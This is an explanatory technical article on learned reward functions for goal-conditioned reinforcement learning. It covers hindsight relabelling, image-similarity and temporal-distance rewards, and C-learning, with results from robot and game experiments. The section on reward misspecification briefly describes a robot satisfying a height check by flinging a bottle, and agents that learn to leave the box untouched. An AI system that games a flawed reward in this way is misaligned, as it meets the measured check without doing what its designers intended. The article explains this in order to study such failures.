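# Learned reward functions for goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

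## Why does goal-conditioned learning need so much reward information?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that controls a robot arm, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a goal at the start of each attempt (push the block to this spot, reach that room) and earns reward for achieving it, so one agent can learn many related tasks. Someone has to supply that reward, which in a simulator usually takes a few lines of code. Nobody knows exactly how to write that code for a robot that folds shirts, so researchers use learned reward functions. These are models that use images, elapsed time, a few human labels or the knowledge in a larger pretrained model to estimate whether a state of the world satisfies a goal.

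Goal-conditioned agents need so much reward information more because of how they learn than because of how many goals a user might name. Their most useful technique is to replay an old attempt as though the agent had been pursuing a different goal, and each replay needs new rewards for that goal, which no user specified.

### The goal-conditioned decision process

At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, collects a reward $r_t$ and arrives in a new state $s_{t+1}$. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. A rollout, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions from one attempt. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards from now on, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 shrinks the later ones:

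$$R_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

A value function predicts that return. The kind that matters most here is the Q-function $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. With an accurate Q-function for the best policy, acting well is easy: pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning algorithms keep past transitions in a store, the replay buffer, and repeatedly pull $Q(s_t,a_t)$ towards the target

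$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

This target does not depend on why the agent took action $a_t$. The action may come from an older version of the policy, a random choice, or the same policy pursuing another goal. Learning from such actions is called off-policy learning, and hindsight methods require it.

Goals enter as one more input. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the Q-function becomes $Q(s,a,g)$, and the reward becomes a function $r(s,g)$ that measures how well state $s$ satisfies goal $g$. What the goal does not touch is the physics. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, write the probability of a rollout $\tau$ as a product, in which $P$ stands for the environment's own probabilities:

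$$\Pr(\tau \mid g) = P(s_1) \prod_{t<T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The goal $g$ appears in the factor for the agent's choices but not in the factor for the environment's response. Pushing a block to the left moves it left whatever goal the agent was pursuing. A recorded rollout therefore remains an accurate record of cause and effect when it is relabeled with a different goal, and only its rewards need to be recomputed.

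### Hindsight experience replay on four bits

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) turned this observation into the field's standard method, known as HER. Its introductory example is a string of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the goal is some other string. At each step, the reward is −1 if the string differs from the goal and 0 if it matches. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that starts by flipping bits at random will in practice never receive a reward other than −1. It can't learn which flips are good from a constant reward.

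To illustrate the method with four bits, suppose the agent starts at 0000 with the goal 0110 and makes four poorly chosen flips. Each step's score in the table depends on the string after the flip, as in the same paper's robot experiments.

| Step | Action | String reached | Reward for 0110 (the commanded goal) | Reward for 1001 (the final string) | Reward for 1000 (a string on the way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
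| 1 | flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | flip bit 3 | 1010 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | flip bit 3 | 1000 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | flip bit 4 | 1001 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The rollout failed to reach 0110. HER stores it with that goal, then stores it again with a goal the agent did reach, such as 1001. This is called relabelling, and 1001 is the hindsight goal. The algorithm keeps the states and actions but recomputes the rewards, so the reward for step 4 is now 0. The Q-learning target for that step is $0 + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(1001, a', 1001)$, one point higher than with the old reward, so the network's estimate for flipping bit 4 at 1000 with goal 1001 goes up. Later updates use the improved estimate for 1000 in the target for step 3, which passes credit back through the rollout. Because the goal is an input to the network, what the network learns about 1001 can carry over to goals the agent has never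 reached, such as 0110.

For each transition, the algorithm computes the reward $r(s_t,a_t,g)$ for the commanded goal and $r(s_t,a_t,g')$ for every hindsight goal $g'$. The four steps in the table therefore needed twelve evaluations, eight of them for hindsight goals. One entry in each hindsight column is known without evaluation, because a state satisfies the goal that the algorithm copied from it. The algorithm can find the others only by evaluating the reward. In the last column, for example, step 1 also earns 0 because the agent happened to pass through 1000 twice. In their robot experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues got the best results with four or eight hindsight goals per transition, drawn from later states in the same episode. That requires five or nine evaluations per step, where ordinary learning needs one.

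The extra reward evaluations let the agent solve tasks it otherwise could not. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the bit-flipping task up to 13 bits, and the same agent with HER solved it up to 50. In a second set of experiments, a simulated arm had to push a box, slide a puck and pick up a box, with a reward that only registered whether the object was within a tolerance of its target. The learner could not solve any of the three tasks without HER, but solved all of them almost perfectly with it. Shaped rewards, which give credit for reducing the distance to the target, worked worse than this binary reward, at least for these tasks and this learner. With the distance-based rewards tested, the agent failed all three tasks with or without HER, and in some runs it learned not to touch the box at all.

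### What the method takes for granted

HER requires its designer to supply a predicate $f_g(s)$ for every goal, which returns 1 if state $s$ satisfies goal $g$ and 0 otherwise. The designer must also supply a map $m$ from each state to some goal that the state satisfies, so that there is a goal to substitute. Andrychowicz and colleagues considered the map "not very restrictive", which was true in their setting because the simulator stores the coordinates of the box, $m$ reads them off, and $f_g$ compares them with the target.

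This assumption is now built into software. The Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*, a programming interface for simulated robot tasks, requires every environment to provide a function `compute_reward(achieved_goal, desired_goal, info)` that an algorithm can call with any substitute goal. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021) describes how HER can change the goal and recompute the reward when training draws a transition from the buffer, which can be long after the robot acted. The function therefore has to stay available after the robot stops moving, and a person standing by to press a button at each success could not replace it.

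Rauber and colleagues carried hindsight over to another family of algorithms, policy gradient methods, and their version makes the assumption easier to see. A policy gradient method does not have to fit a Q-function. It adjusts the policy's parameters directly, so that actions which led to reward become more probable, and for this it averages over rollouts that the policy itself would produce. A rollout recorded under goal $g$ is a biased sample of what the policy would do under $g'$. The correction is an importance ratio, by which the method multiplies the reward $r(s_t, g')$ at step $t$:

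$$\prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k, g')}{\pi(a_k \mid s_k, g)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the recorded actions if the agent had pursued the hindsight goal, and the denominator is their probability under the goal it actually pursued. The environment's factors cancel because they do not depend on the goal. The reward therefore counts double if the policy would have chosen the recorded actions twice as often under $g'$, and counts very little if it would hardly ever have chosen them. Products of many ratios vary widely, and the plain estimator was unstable in preliminary experiments, so the final method normalises the ratios across rollouts. On a 16-bit version of the flipping task, the normalised method learned reliably while ordinary policy gradients did no better than chance. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, however, with larger batches and only three hindsight goals per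 episode, ordinary policy gradients produced the better policy.

The ratio corrects for the mismatch in the actions but not for errors in the reward, so a wrong $r(s_t,g')$ still enters the gradient with a correct weight. Rauber and colleagues therefore start their derivation by assuming that the agent knows $r(s,g)$ for every combination of state and goal, and they note that earlier work on hindsight made the same assumption. Their suggestions for future work include "approximating the reward function to reduce required supervision", which is the subject of research on learned goal rewards.

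### Every goal at once

Goal-conditioned algorithms need more reward information now than they did nine years ago. HER picks only a few hindsight goals per transition because each additional goal takes more computation. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit for finite sets of goals. Its network, LEO, takes only the state as input and outputs a value for each pair of goal and action, so a single pass updates the estimates for all goals together. With 512 goals, LEO ran only 34% slower than learning about one goal, while relabelling each transition 512 times was 264 times slower than LEO.

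The test bed was Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and fighting that generates a new world for each episode. The agent never sees the same screen twice, so "reach this exact state" makes no sense as a goal. The goals were instead 512 conditions (136 for a simpler version of the game), such as holding five pieces of wood, owning a stone pickaxe, standing next to a furnace or reaching a certain dungeon level. On the full game, LEO clearly beat HER and the baselines that learned only about commanded goals. It did worse on some easy goals, apparently because the network has to divide its capacity among all 512. The best results came from using LEO as a teacher for a conventional goal-conditioned network, but even that combination leaves much of the game unsolved. In one variant, after a billion steps, the agent collected a piece of wood on command every time, a piece of coal 57% of the time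 and a piece of iron 1% of the time.

For each transition, LEO needs a vector of rewards, one for every goal. Over a billion steps, that is roughly 500 billion rewards. Matthews and colleagues state that they assume oracle access to the reward function, meaning a source that can be queried freely and returns the correct reward for any state and goal. In Craftax, the game provides this, because code can check each of the 512 conditions directly from the observation. LEO removes the computational obstacle to learning about every goal, but it still needs a reward for each one.

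### Why "fold the laundry" does not fit

Much of the literature uses a stricter form of the assumption than HER needed. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, define the reward as

$$r(s,g) = \mathbb{I}\{\phi(s) = g\}$$

where $\phi$ extracts from each state the one goal that it achieves, and the reward is 1 if that goal equals $g$ and 0 otherwise. For an ant-shaped robot in a maze this is natural: $\phi(s)$ is the robot's position, and every state has exactly one.

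Matthews and colleagues give "wash up the dishes" and "fold the laundry" as examples of goals that people want in practice but that this formula cannot express. A house with clean dishes and folded shirts satisfies both goals, but $\phi$ can return only one of them, so the equality test scores the other as a failure. The same problem occurs in a single frame of Craftax, where the agent may hold five pieces of wood and a stone pickaxe while standing beside a furnace. HER's original formulation avoids this problem because its mapping only has to return some goal that the state satisfies, and separate predicates $f_g$ determine whether the state satisfies any other goal. But someone then has to write $f_g$ for folded laundry, and no target coordinates separate the countless arrangements of cloth that count as folded from the countless others that do not.

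Goals that specify only some state variables fall between exact states and household chores. When the goal is a complete state, a robot that places a cube correctly still fails unless its arm also ends in the recorded pose with the recorded velocities. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) builds on the fact that reaching a state shows that the agent can reach every set of states containing it. The method adds to the goal a list of ones and zeros that marks which state variables count, and relabels with many such lists. On simulated manipulation tasks, average success rose from 24.5% with full-state goals to 55.0%, compared with 60.6% for agents whose designers had picked out the relevant variables by hand beforehand. In a simple maze, where the state held nothing irrelevant, the change made no difference. The method widens the range of goals that a computer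 can check automatically, but each goal is still a choice of variables with values for them to match. "Folded" does not fit this form because it is a relation among many points on a piece of cloth, and a robot with a camera does not have those points as state variables.

### What supervision costs

Researchers who need the reward on real hardware have often used extra instruments to measure it. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) lists examples, including an inertial sensor on a door handle to determine the handle's angle and whether the door is open, motion-capture markers on objects, scales underneath them, and a second robot arm that holds the object so that the position of its gripper shows where the object is. Each task needs its own installation. Rope, cloth, food and granular material are very hard to instrument, because the sensors would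 have to cover every part of the object. Most laboratories install the instruments only for training, so the robot cannot keep learning once it leaves the laboratory.

Training in simulation avoids the need for measuring instruments, but it requires a simulator that resembles the world closely enough for the policy to transfer. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a pick-and-place policy in simulation and then moved it to a physical arm, where a separate network estimated the position of the box from camera images. The policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after they retrained it with about a centimetre of artificial noise in its observations. The physical arm needed no reward because all the learning took place in simulation, where the position of the box was already known.

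Even in a simulator, someone has to write a check for success. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) lists one per task: the bottle is at least 0.25 m high, the credit card is 0.18 m above its starting point, the lightbulb has turned more than a full circle. These checks are exact and easy to compute, but they cover only what the simulator measures. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) illustrates this limit by contrasting an object's distance, which code can compute from the recorded poses, with cleanliness, which requires some other kind of evidence.

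The remaining option is for people to supply the rewards. According to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning on real robots still relies either on humans who label episodes by hand or on hand-crafted reward functions that are brittle and take long trial and error to tune. Labelling each episode once is manageable in a short experiment, but relabelling requires far more judgments. The training schedule that Andrychowicz and colleagues report comes to 160,000 episodes. With 50 steps per episode (the limit in Rauber and colleagues' version of the pushing task) and four hindsight goals per transition in addition to the original goal, the learner would need 40 million judgments, most of them about goals that no user had asked for.

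One way to reduce the reward information needed is to give reward only when the state reached is identical to the goal, where the answer is certain. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests HER under this restriction. From camera images, the agent learned a reasonable policy for moving its gripper to a point but made no meaningful progress on the harder tasks of pushing an object and putting one in a bin. From state variables, it did significantly worse than with the correct reward function. The test is weak evidence against exact matching in general, because it was a baseline in an appendix and lacked the refinements that Lin and colleagues use to make exact matching work better. It does suggest that HER's usual results depend heavily on also rewarding near matches.

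### True and learned rewards

The alternative is to approximate the true reward, which correctly indicates whether the agent achieved the intended goal. A learned reward, written $\hat r(s,g)$, is an approximation fitted to data and used in place of the true reward. Some learned rewards are success detectors, which output only yes or no, while others are progress rewards, which give partial credit for getting closer to the goal.

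A yes-or-no reward can be wrong in two ways. Following Lin and colleagues, let $S_+(g)$ be the set of states that actually achieve $g$. A false positive is a reward given for a state outside this set, as when a heaped shirt looks flat from the camera's angle. A false negative is a reward withheld for a state inside it, as when a neatly folded shirt lies in shadow. Unlike an oracle, a learned reward can make both errors, for the commanded goal and for every hindsight goal that relabelling substitutes for it.

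Reward misspecification is the broader term for any mismatch between the reward used in training and what its designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified if it does not preserve the true objective's ranking of outcomes. A single false positive meets this definition because it gives a failure the same reward as a success. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) divides misspecification into three types. In misweighting, the reward includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights, such as too much for a short commute and too little for gentle acceleration. In an ontological error, the reward uses a different quantity to represent the same concept. In a scope error, the reward measures the right thing over too small a domain.

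None of the three requires a learned model. The check "the bottle is at least 0.25 m high" has no fitting error, but a robot that flung the bottle into the air would satisfy it. A success detector trained on labels from that check would learn to classify flung bottles as successes, and would add its own errors.

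## Can similarity between observations serve as the reward?

If the goal is an image, a robot with a camera can compute a reward without labels. A network encodes the current image and the goal image as two lists of numbers, and the reward increases as the lists get closer. This works well with hindsight relabelling because any recorded frame can serve as a goal and the same formula scores every pair of frames. However, the network can give similar encodings to two images that differ greatly in ways that matter for the task.

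### Imagined goals

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, built a complete learning system on this idea, known as RIG. It starts by moving the robot at random and training a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the resulting images, 10,000 of them for most of the simulated tasks. A VAE is a pair of networks. The encoder $q(z \mid s)$ compresses an image $s$ into a normal distribution over a short vector $z$, the latent, and the decoder $p(s \mid z)$ reconstructs the image from it. Training maximises

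$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid s)}[\log p(s \mid z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term favours accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder when its output distribution differs from a standard normal distribution $p(z)$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Because of the second term, a latent drawn from $p(z)$ usually decodes to a plausible image.

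If $e(s)$ is the mean of the encoder's distribution, the reward is the negative distance between the two latents:

$$\hat r(s,g) = -\lVert e(s) - e(g) \rVert$$

Nair and colleagues also tried weighting each dimension by the encoder's precision, which ties the reward to the probability of the latent goal. Plain Euclidean distance worked better, and they suspect this was because very small variances produced enormous rewards.

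Before each practice attempt, RIG draws a latent goal from a normal distribution fitted to the encoded training images. These imagined goals don't need to match any existing image. When relabeling, RIG draws half the goals from the same distribution and, as in HER, takes the other half from later states in the same rollout. A distance-based reward gives some information even about goals the rollout never reached, whereas a yes-or-no reward would score nearly every imagined goal as a failure. In simulated pushing, the even mixture of goals beat either source alone by a large margin.

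In the main hardware test, a robot arm pushed a puck using only camera images as input. After about 25,000 samples of experience, the puck ended an average of 4.5 cm from its target over 15 attempts, compared with 14.9 cm for HER with pixel distance as the reward. That baseline also had to learn its policy from raw pixels, so the gap is not due to the reward alone. In simulations where only the reward differed, latent distance still led to faster learning than pixel distance. The puck's position was unknown while the real arm was training, so the published learning curve for pushing shows latent distance. That curve could have improved without the puck moving closer to its target, so only the hand measurements at the end show that the puck did move closer.

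### Telling the goal from decoys

A VAE has to reconstruct everything in the image, including things the agent cannot affect. Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018) instead trained the encoder to identify which goal the agent was pursuing from the state it ended in, a method they called DISCERN (*Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*).

The agent receives a goal image $g$ from a store of past observations and acts for a fixed number of steps. The encoder turns the final state and the goal into vectors of length 1, whose dot product $\ell_g$ is their cosine similarity. The algorithm then draws four other images $d_1,\dots,d_4$ from the store as decoys and adjusts the encoder to maximise

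$$\log \frac{\exp(5\,\ell_g)}{\exp(5\,\ell_g) + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \exp(5\,\ell_{d_k})}$$

This is the log-probability of picking the true goal out of five candidates. The policy receives a reward of $\max(0, \ell_g)$ at the last step. The reward leaves out the decoys because they would only add noise.

In the video game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among fish. The submarine's final position carries information about the agent's goal, but the positions of the fish don't, because the fish move the same way whatever the goal is. Representing the fish therefore doesn't help the encoder, so the trained policy matched the position of the submarine in the goal image but not those of the fish.

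Warde-Farley and colleagues counted a goal as achieved if the player's avatar ended no further from its position in the goal image than 10% of the playable range, both horizontally and vertically. DISCERN achieved a large share of the goals in Seaquest and in Montezuma's Revenge. Agents that used the same policy architecture and relabelling, but were trained with rewards based on pixel distance, an autoencoder or an adversarially trained network, did not reliably achieve goals in either game.

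The relabelling mattered as much as the encoder. In a quarter of episodes, DISCERN replaces the goal with one of the last three frames and sets the reward to 1 without using the encoder. Without this relabelling, it achieved only 11.4% of goals in Seaquest and 8% in Montezuma's Revenge. With relabelling in every episode and no learned reward, it achieved 12% and 11.4%, about as many as a random policy, because every episode then earns a reward of 1 and the policy has no failures to compare with its successes.

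DISCERN's encoder can also leave out things the policy has not yet learned to control, even if they matter to the user. On a task with a pole hinged to a moving cart, the agent learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle.

### The arm and the puck

Suppose a camera looks down on a table where the robot arm covers 800 pixels and the puck covers 20. Neither overlaps its position in the goal image. The arm accounts for 1,600 mismatched pixels (800 where it is and 800 where it should be) and the puck for 40. If the arm moves to its pose in the goal image without moving the puck, the mismatch falls by about 98%, from 1,640 pixels to 40.

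The agent then has good reason to stay put. If the reward at each step is minus the mismatch, with no discounting, moving the arm out of its goal pose to fetch the puck lowers the reward by up to 1,600 per step, while a correctly placed puck raises it by only 40 per step afterwards. At that maximum, it takes 40 later steps to make up for each step away, so in a 50-step episode even a two-step detour lowers the total reward. The puck's share of the mismatch also can't guide the agent, since it stays at 40 whether the puck is 3 cm or 30 cm from its target.

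In *Robustness via Retrying*, Ebert, Dasari and colleagues (2018) described the same failure in robots that plan with predicted video. A cost computed over the whole image leads the planner to match the arm and neglect small objects. In their remedy, the user marks the object in the starting and goal images, a second network tracks the marked points, and the cost counts only the distance between them. *Know Thyself* (2021) instead splits the cost into one part for the robot's pose and another for the pixels outside the robot. Both remedies need extra information, either marks from a user or a way to tell which pixels belong to the robot.

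RIG's results with a real puck suggest that a learned encoder can reduce the imbalance. But a VAE's reconstruction error is also a sum over pixels, so a small object has little influence on what the latent retains. *Goal-Directed Exploration and Skill Reuse* (Pong, 2021), a thesis by one of RIG's inventors, describes a task in which the robot must push a puck to one place and then move its hand to another. Earlier methods typically got the hand close to its goal but did much worse with the puck, which Pong attributes to an overly greedy strategy.

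### What a goal image leaves open

Even a perfect measure of similarity would not determine what the person who took the picture wanted. A goal image meant to show a mug on a shelf also records the lighting, a chair in the corner and the robot's pose. *RT-Sketch* (2024) calls goal images over-specified for this reason. They can also omit needed information. *Rearrangement* (2020) points out that an image does not determine where objects outside the frame should go and may be unable to show that one object belongs inside another.

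One remedy is to leave irrelevant details out of the goal or the representation. RT-Sketch accepts hand-drawn goals, so the user can omit an irrelevant object such as a chair, but it trains its policy by imitating demonstrations and so doesn't need a reward that compares states with the drawing. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) uses weak labels to learn a representation with a separate dimension for each factor of variation, and tests it with distractor objects and randomised lighting and colours. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020) represents each object separately instead of encoding the whole image as a single code.

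Other remedies give the agent more than one picture. Rearrangement proposes a sequence of images from camera positions chosen to resolve the ambiguity. Pong describes goals that are probability distributions, which an algorithm can fit to example states. If the mug is on the shelf in every example but the chair is somewhere different each time, a fitted normal distribution is narrow for the mug's position and wide for the chair's, so the chair's position matters little. Relabelling such a goal means replacing both the distribution's centre and its spread, which was important in Pong's experiments.

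### Frozen pretrained features

*DINO-WM* (2024) uses DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large set of unlabelled images, in place of an encoder trained for the task. DINOv2 stays frozen while a second network, the world model, learns to predict how DINOv2's features change when the robot acts. A planner tries many action sequences in the world model and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the features of the goal image. The planner uses this distance to choose actions, not as a reward to train a policy, but the distance still serves to measure closeness to the goal and can mislead in the same way as a reward.

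The approach works well near its training conditions. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) reports that DINO-WM achieved 92% success at pushing a T-shaped block to a target pose and 86% at moving a cube. In a separate robustness test with the T-shaped block, DINO-WM succeeded in only 20% of trials with the scene unchanged, and in 4% when the size of the pusher changed.

Such failures could come from the world model's predictions or from the distance. In *DOCK*, Liu and Ding (2026) removed prediction error by running every candidate action sequence in a simulator, so the planner compared true outcomes with the goal. They tested six frozen encoders from the DINO family and V-JEPA, a similar family trained on video, on 21 tasks of placing an object in a kitchen. The rank correlation between feature distance and the object's true distance from its goal was at most 0.11, where 1 means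 identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The arm-and-puck problem also remained with pretrained features. In a wider set of manipulation tasks, background patches accounted for 64% of the feature distance, the robot for 33% and the object for 2.8%.

The table gives their planning results with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

| Distance to the goal | Rank correlation, arm hidden | Tasks solved, arm hidden | Tasks solved, arm visible |
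|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, whole image | 0.05 | 8 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| Frozen features, averaged over the object | 0.35 | 9 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Centre of the object's outline | 0.87 | 9 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| DOCK | 0.92 | 15 of 21 | 12 of 21 |

DOCK adjusts the encoder with data from the robot's own joints. While the gripper holds an object, the two move together, so the object's displacement can be calculated from the joint angles. Training makes differences between the encoder's outputs match that displacement. With the arm hidden, this method solved as many tasks as a planner given the object's true position. No human labelled the displacements, but the simulator supplied the object's outline, which a real robot would have to get another way.

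The frozen features often contain the missing information. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) could locate the object from frozen DINOv2 features with a simple linear readout. But moving the robot's hand by 5 cm affected the distance between those features 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object off target. A planner using that distance solved none of 72 object-manipulation episodes, even with a perfect simulator for its predictions.

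Improving a world model's predictions does not fix its latent distance, and *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves why for models that learn their own latent space. Suppose the latent displacements from the current state to two goals are (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first goal is closer. Dividing the second coordinate by 4 throughout the model changes the displacements to (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), which makes the second goal closer. The encoder and the predictor can both adjust for the change of scale, so the predictions stay exactly as accurate. In the experiments of *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), choosing the world model with the lowest prediction error selected against the property that planning depends on.

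The distance between images also fails in navigation once the goal is far away, even though there is no small object to overlook. Sakib and colleagues tested five encoders and raw pixels, measuring how often a move that brought the agent closer to the goal also reduced this distance. In a maze, it did so 85 to 98% of the time when the goal was one short move away and 52 to 65% of the time when it was six moves away, where chance is 50%. A position behind a wall can look almost like the goal but be a long walk from it.

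Several fixes therefore use the distance only at close range. You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, link each recorded observation to its nearest neighbours and measure the shortest path through these links. This raised success from 27% to 95% for the farthest goals in a two-room task, though the encoder was trained on the task rather than pretrained and frozen. Sakib and colleagues aim the planner at a recorded frame a little way ahead. When these frames came from a demonstration of the episode being tested, the planner solved 65 of 72 episodes, up from none, because matching the arm's next recorded pose also moved the object as recorded. This is an upper limit, since such a demonstration would not normally be available. Their practical version finds its targets in the world model's training data, and it raised success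 on the T-shaped block from 5% to 71% for goals 150 steps away.

Other methods keep the frozen features and train a small model on top of them. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) fits a function of DINOv3 features and a written goal to rank states as a ground-truth reward would, so training requires that reward. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) needs only a signal that an attempt succeeded. It trains an adapter to place later frames of a successful attempt closer to the goal than earlier ones, beginning with easy starts near the goal. In a two-room task, success rose from 54% to 98% overall, and from 6 to 24 of the 25 cases where the goal was in the other room.

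The order of frames is a rough measure of elapsed time. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) had already used the number of steps between images as a distance. Its rationale was that an arm can change its pose in very few steps, so this distance gives more weight to the objects.

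## Can the time needed to reach a goal serve as the reward?

Elapsed time measures closeness to a goal without regard to how the goal looks. Suppose the agent receives −1 for every step it begins outside the goal, and 0 from its arrival onwards. If it arrives after $d$ steps, its undiscounted return is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} (-1) = -d$$

Maximising the return then means arriving as early as possible. The best policy's value function equals minus the temporal distance, the number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. A discount factor changes the return to $-(1-\gamma^d)/(1-\gamma)$, which keeps goals in the same order but makes the returns of distant goals nearly equal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, goals 10 and 100 steps away have returns of −9.6 and −63.4, while goals 500 and 1,000 steps away have returns of −99.3 and −100.

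The −1 reward still requires a check for whether the agent has reached the goal. A learned distance can do without this check, because it can be trained on the number of steps between states in any rollout. For example, the frame at step 12 came eight steps before the frame at step 20, whatever the agent was trying to do. Step counts also reflect facts that image similarity misses, such as a wall between two places that look alike. They can also differ by direction. A robot can knock over a tower in a few steps and need hundreds to rebuild it, whereas the distance between two encodings is the same both ways.

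### Regression on step counts

Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, alternate between two stages. First the current policy collects rollouts, and a network $\hat d$ learns to predict the number of steps between a state $s_i$ and a later state $s_j$ of the same rollout by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat d(s_i,s_j) - (j-i)\big)^2\Big]$$

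Then an off-policy algorithm trains the policy with $-\hat d(s_t,g)$ as the reward at every step.

Adding up distances can account for the risk of failure, which an agent ignores if it simply moves to the state with the smallest distance. The distance estimates minus the return only for attempts that succeed, because the network is trained only on pairs in which the agent did get from the first state to the second. Hartikainen and colleagues illustrate this with two routes. The risky route takes two steps and reaches the goal with probability $p$, and otherwise ends in a state with no way out. The safe route takes three steps and always arrives. The distance by the risky route is 2 however small $p$ is, so a greedy agent always takes it. A sum of distances penalises the dead end for as long as the agent stays there, provided the network assigns it a large distance. No rollout contains a step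 count from the dead end to the goal, so this depends on how the network generalises.

The sum still favours short routes. With exact predictions, it is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 for a five-step route and 21 for a six-step route. Hartikainen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the alternation converges to the shortest path. In their simulated valve task, the greedy version failed with both state variables and images as input, even though the simulation had no randomness and so no risky routes. They write that they do not fully understand why.

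A physical robot hand with nine joints learned in eight hours to turn a valve by 180 degrees, using camera images of 32 by 32 pixels. Ten times during the first four hours, a person looked at the final images of recent attempts and picked the one closest to the desired result, which the agent then used as its goal. The step counts supplied the reward. The hand did about as well as with a shaped reward based on the true state of the valve. In simulation, hindsight replay with a reward of −1 per step until arrival learned the task from state variables but failed from images, where the learned distance succeeded. Rewards that favour the same behaviour can therefore differ greatly in how easily an agent learns from them.

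The distances describe the policy that produced the rollouts, so the network must learn from recent experience rather than a large store of old data. The network also underestimates long distances, because a 100-step rollout contains no pair of states more than 100 steps apart. Hartikainen and colleagues did not find this bias a major limitation in practice, since it shrinks for short distances.

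### The odds of reaching the goal

A network that estimates how likely the goal is to come up at all avoids the assumption of success. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, train a classifier $C(s,a,g)$ to tell states that follow an action from random ones. A positive example pairs a recorded state and action with a state from later in the same rollout, at a randomly chosen gap that is usually short. A negative example pairs them with a random state from the data. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier outputs

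$$C(s,a,g) = \frac{p_+(g \mid s,a)}{p_+(g \mid s,a) + p(g)}$$

where $p_+$ is the probability density of $g$ among future states, with later ones discounted by $\gamma$, and $p(g)$ is its density among the random states. Rearranging gives the odds:

$$\frac{C}{1-C} = \frac{p_+(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

An output of 0.8 means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the goal is four times as likely among the states that follow this action as among random states. If another action in the same state gets 0.5, its odds are 1 and the goal is no more likely than among random states, so the policy should choose the first action. The algorithm never has to estimate $p(g)$ because it is the same for both actions. The algorithm uses densities because, in a continuous world with some randomness, the probability of reaching any exact state is zero, and the Q-function for an exact-match reward would be zero everywhere.

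The odds also rank the two routes correctly. If the agent stays at the goal once it arrives, its discounted probability of being there is $p\gamma$ by the risky route and $\gamma^2$ by the safe one. The risky route is better only if $p > \gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it must succeed more than 99% of the time.

So far the classifier describes whichever policy recorded the data. To evaluate a different policy, C-learning uses a recursion like that of Q-learning. If $w(s,a,g)$ stands for the odds, $s'$ for the next state and $a'$ for the new policy's action there, then

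$$w(s,a,g) = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{p(s'=g \mid s,a)}{p(g)} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(s',a',g)\big]$$

The first term, which acts as the reward, is the density of reaching the goal on the next step, relative to how common the goal is in the data. The algorithm never computes this term. Training uses the actual next state as a positive example with weight $1-\gamma$, and uses each random goal twice, as a negative example with weight 1 and as a positive example with weight $\gamma w(s',a',g)$. If the odds at the next state are 4 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the random goal's weights are 1 and 3.96, so the target for the current state is 3.96/4.96, or about 0.798. This is slightly below the probability of 0.8 at the next state, so credit passes back through the rollout without anyone scoring the states.

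The recursion also helps explain what share of goals hindsight relabelling should draw at random rather than from the rollout's own future, a setting users usually have to tune. By comparing the two training objectives, Eysenbach and colleagues predicted that Q-learning would do best with a random share of $(1+\gamma)/2$ when the other goals are next states. In their experiments, the best value was very close to this. C-learning has no such setting. It performed about as well as the best relabelling baseline on simple simulated tasks and better on manipulation tasks with a robot arm.

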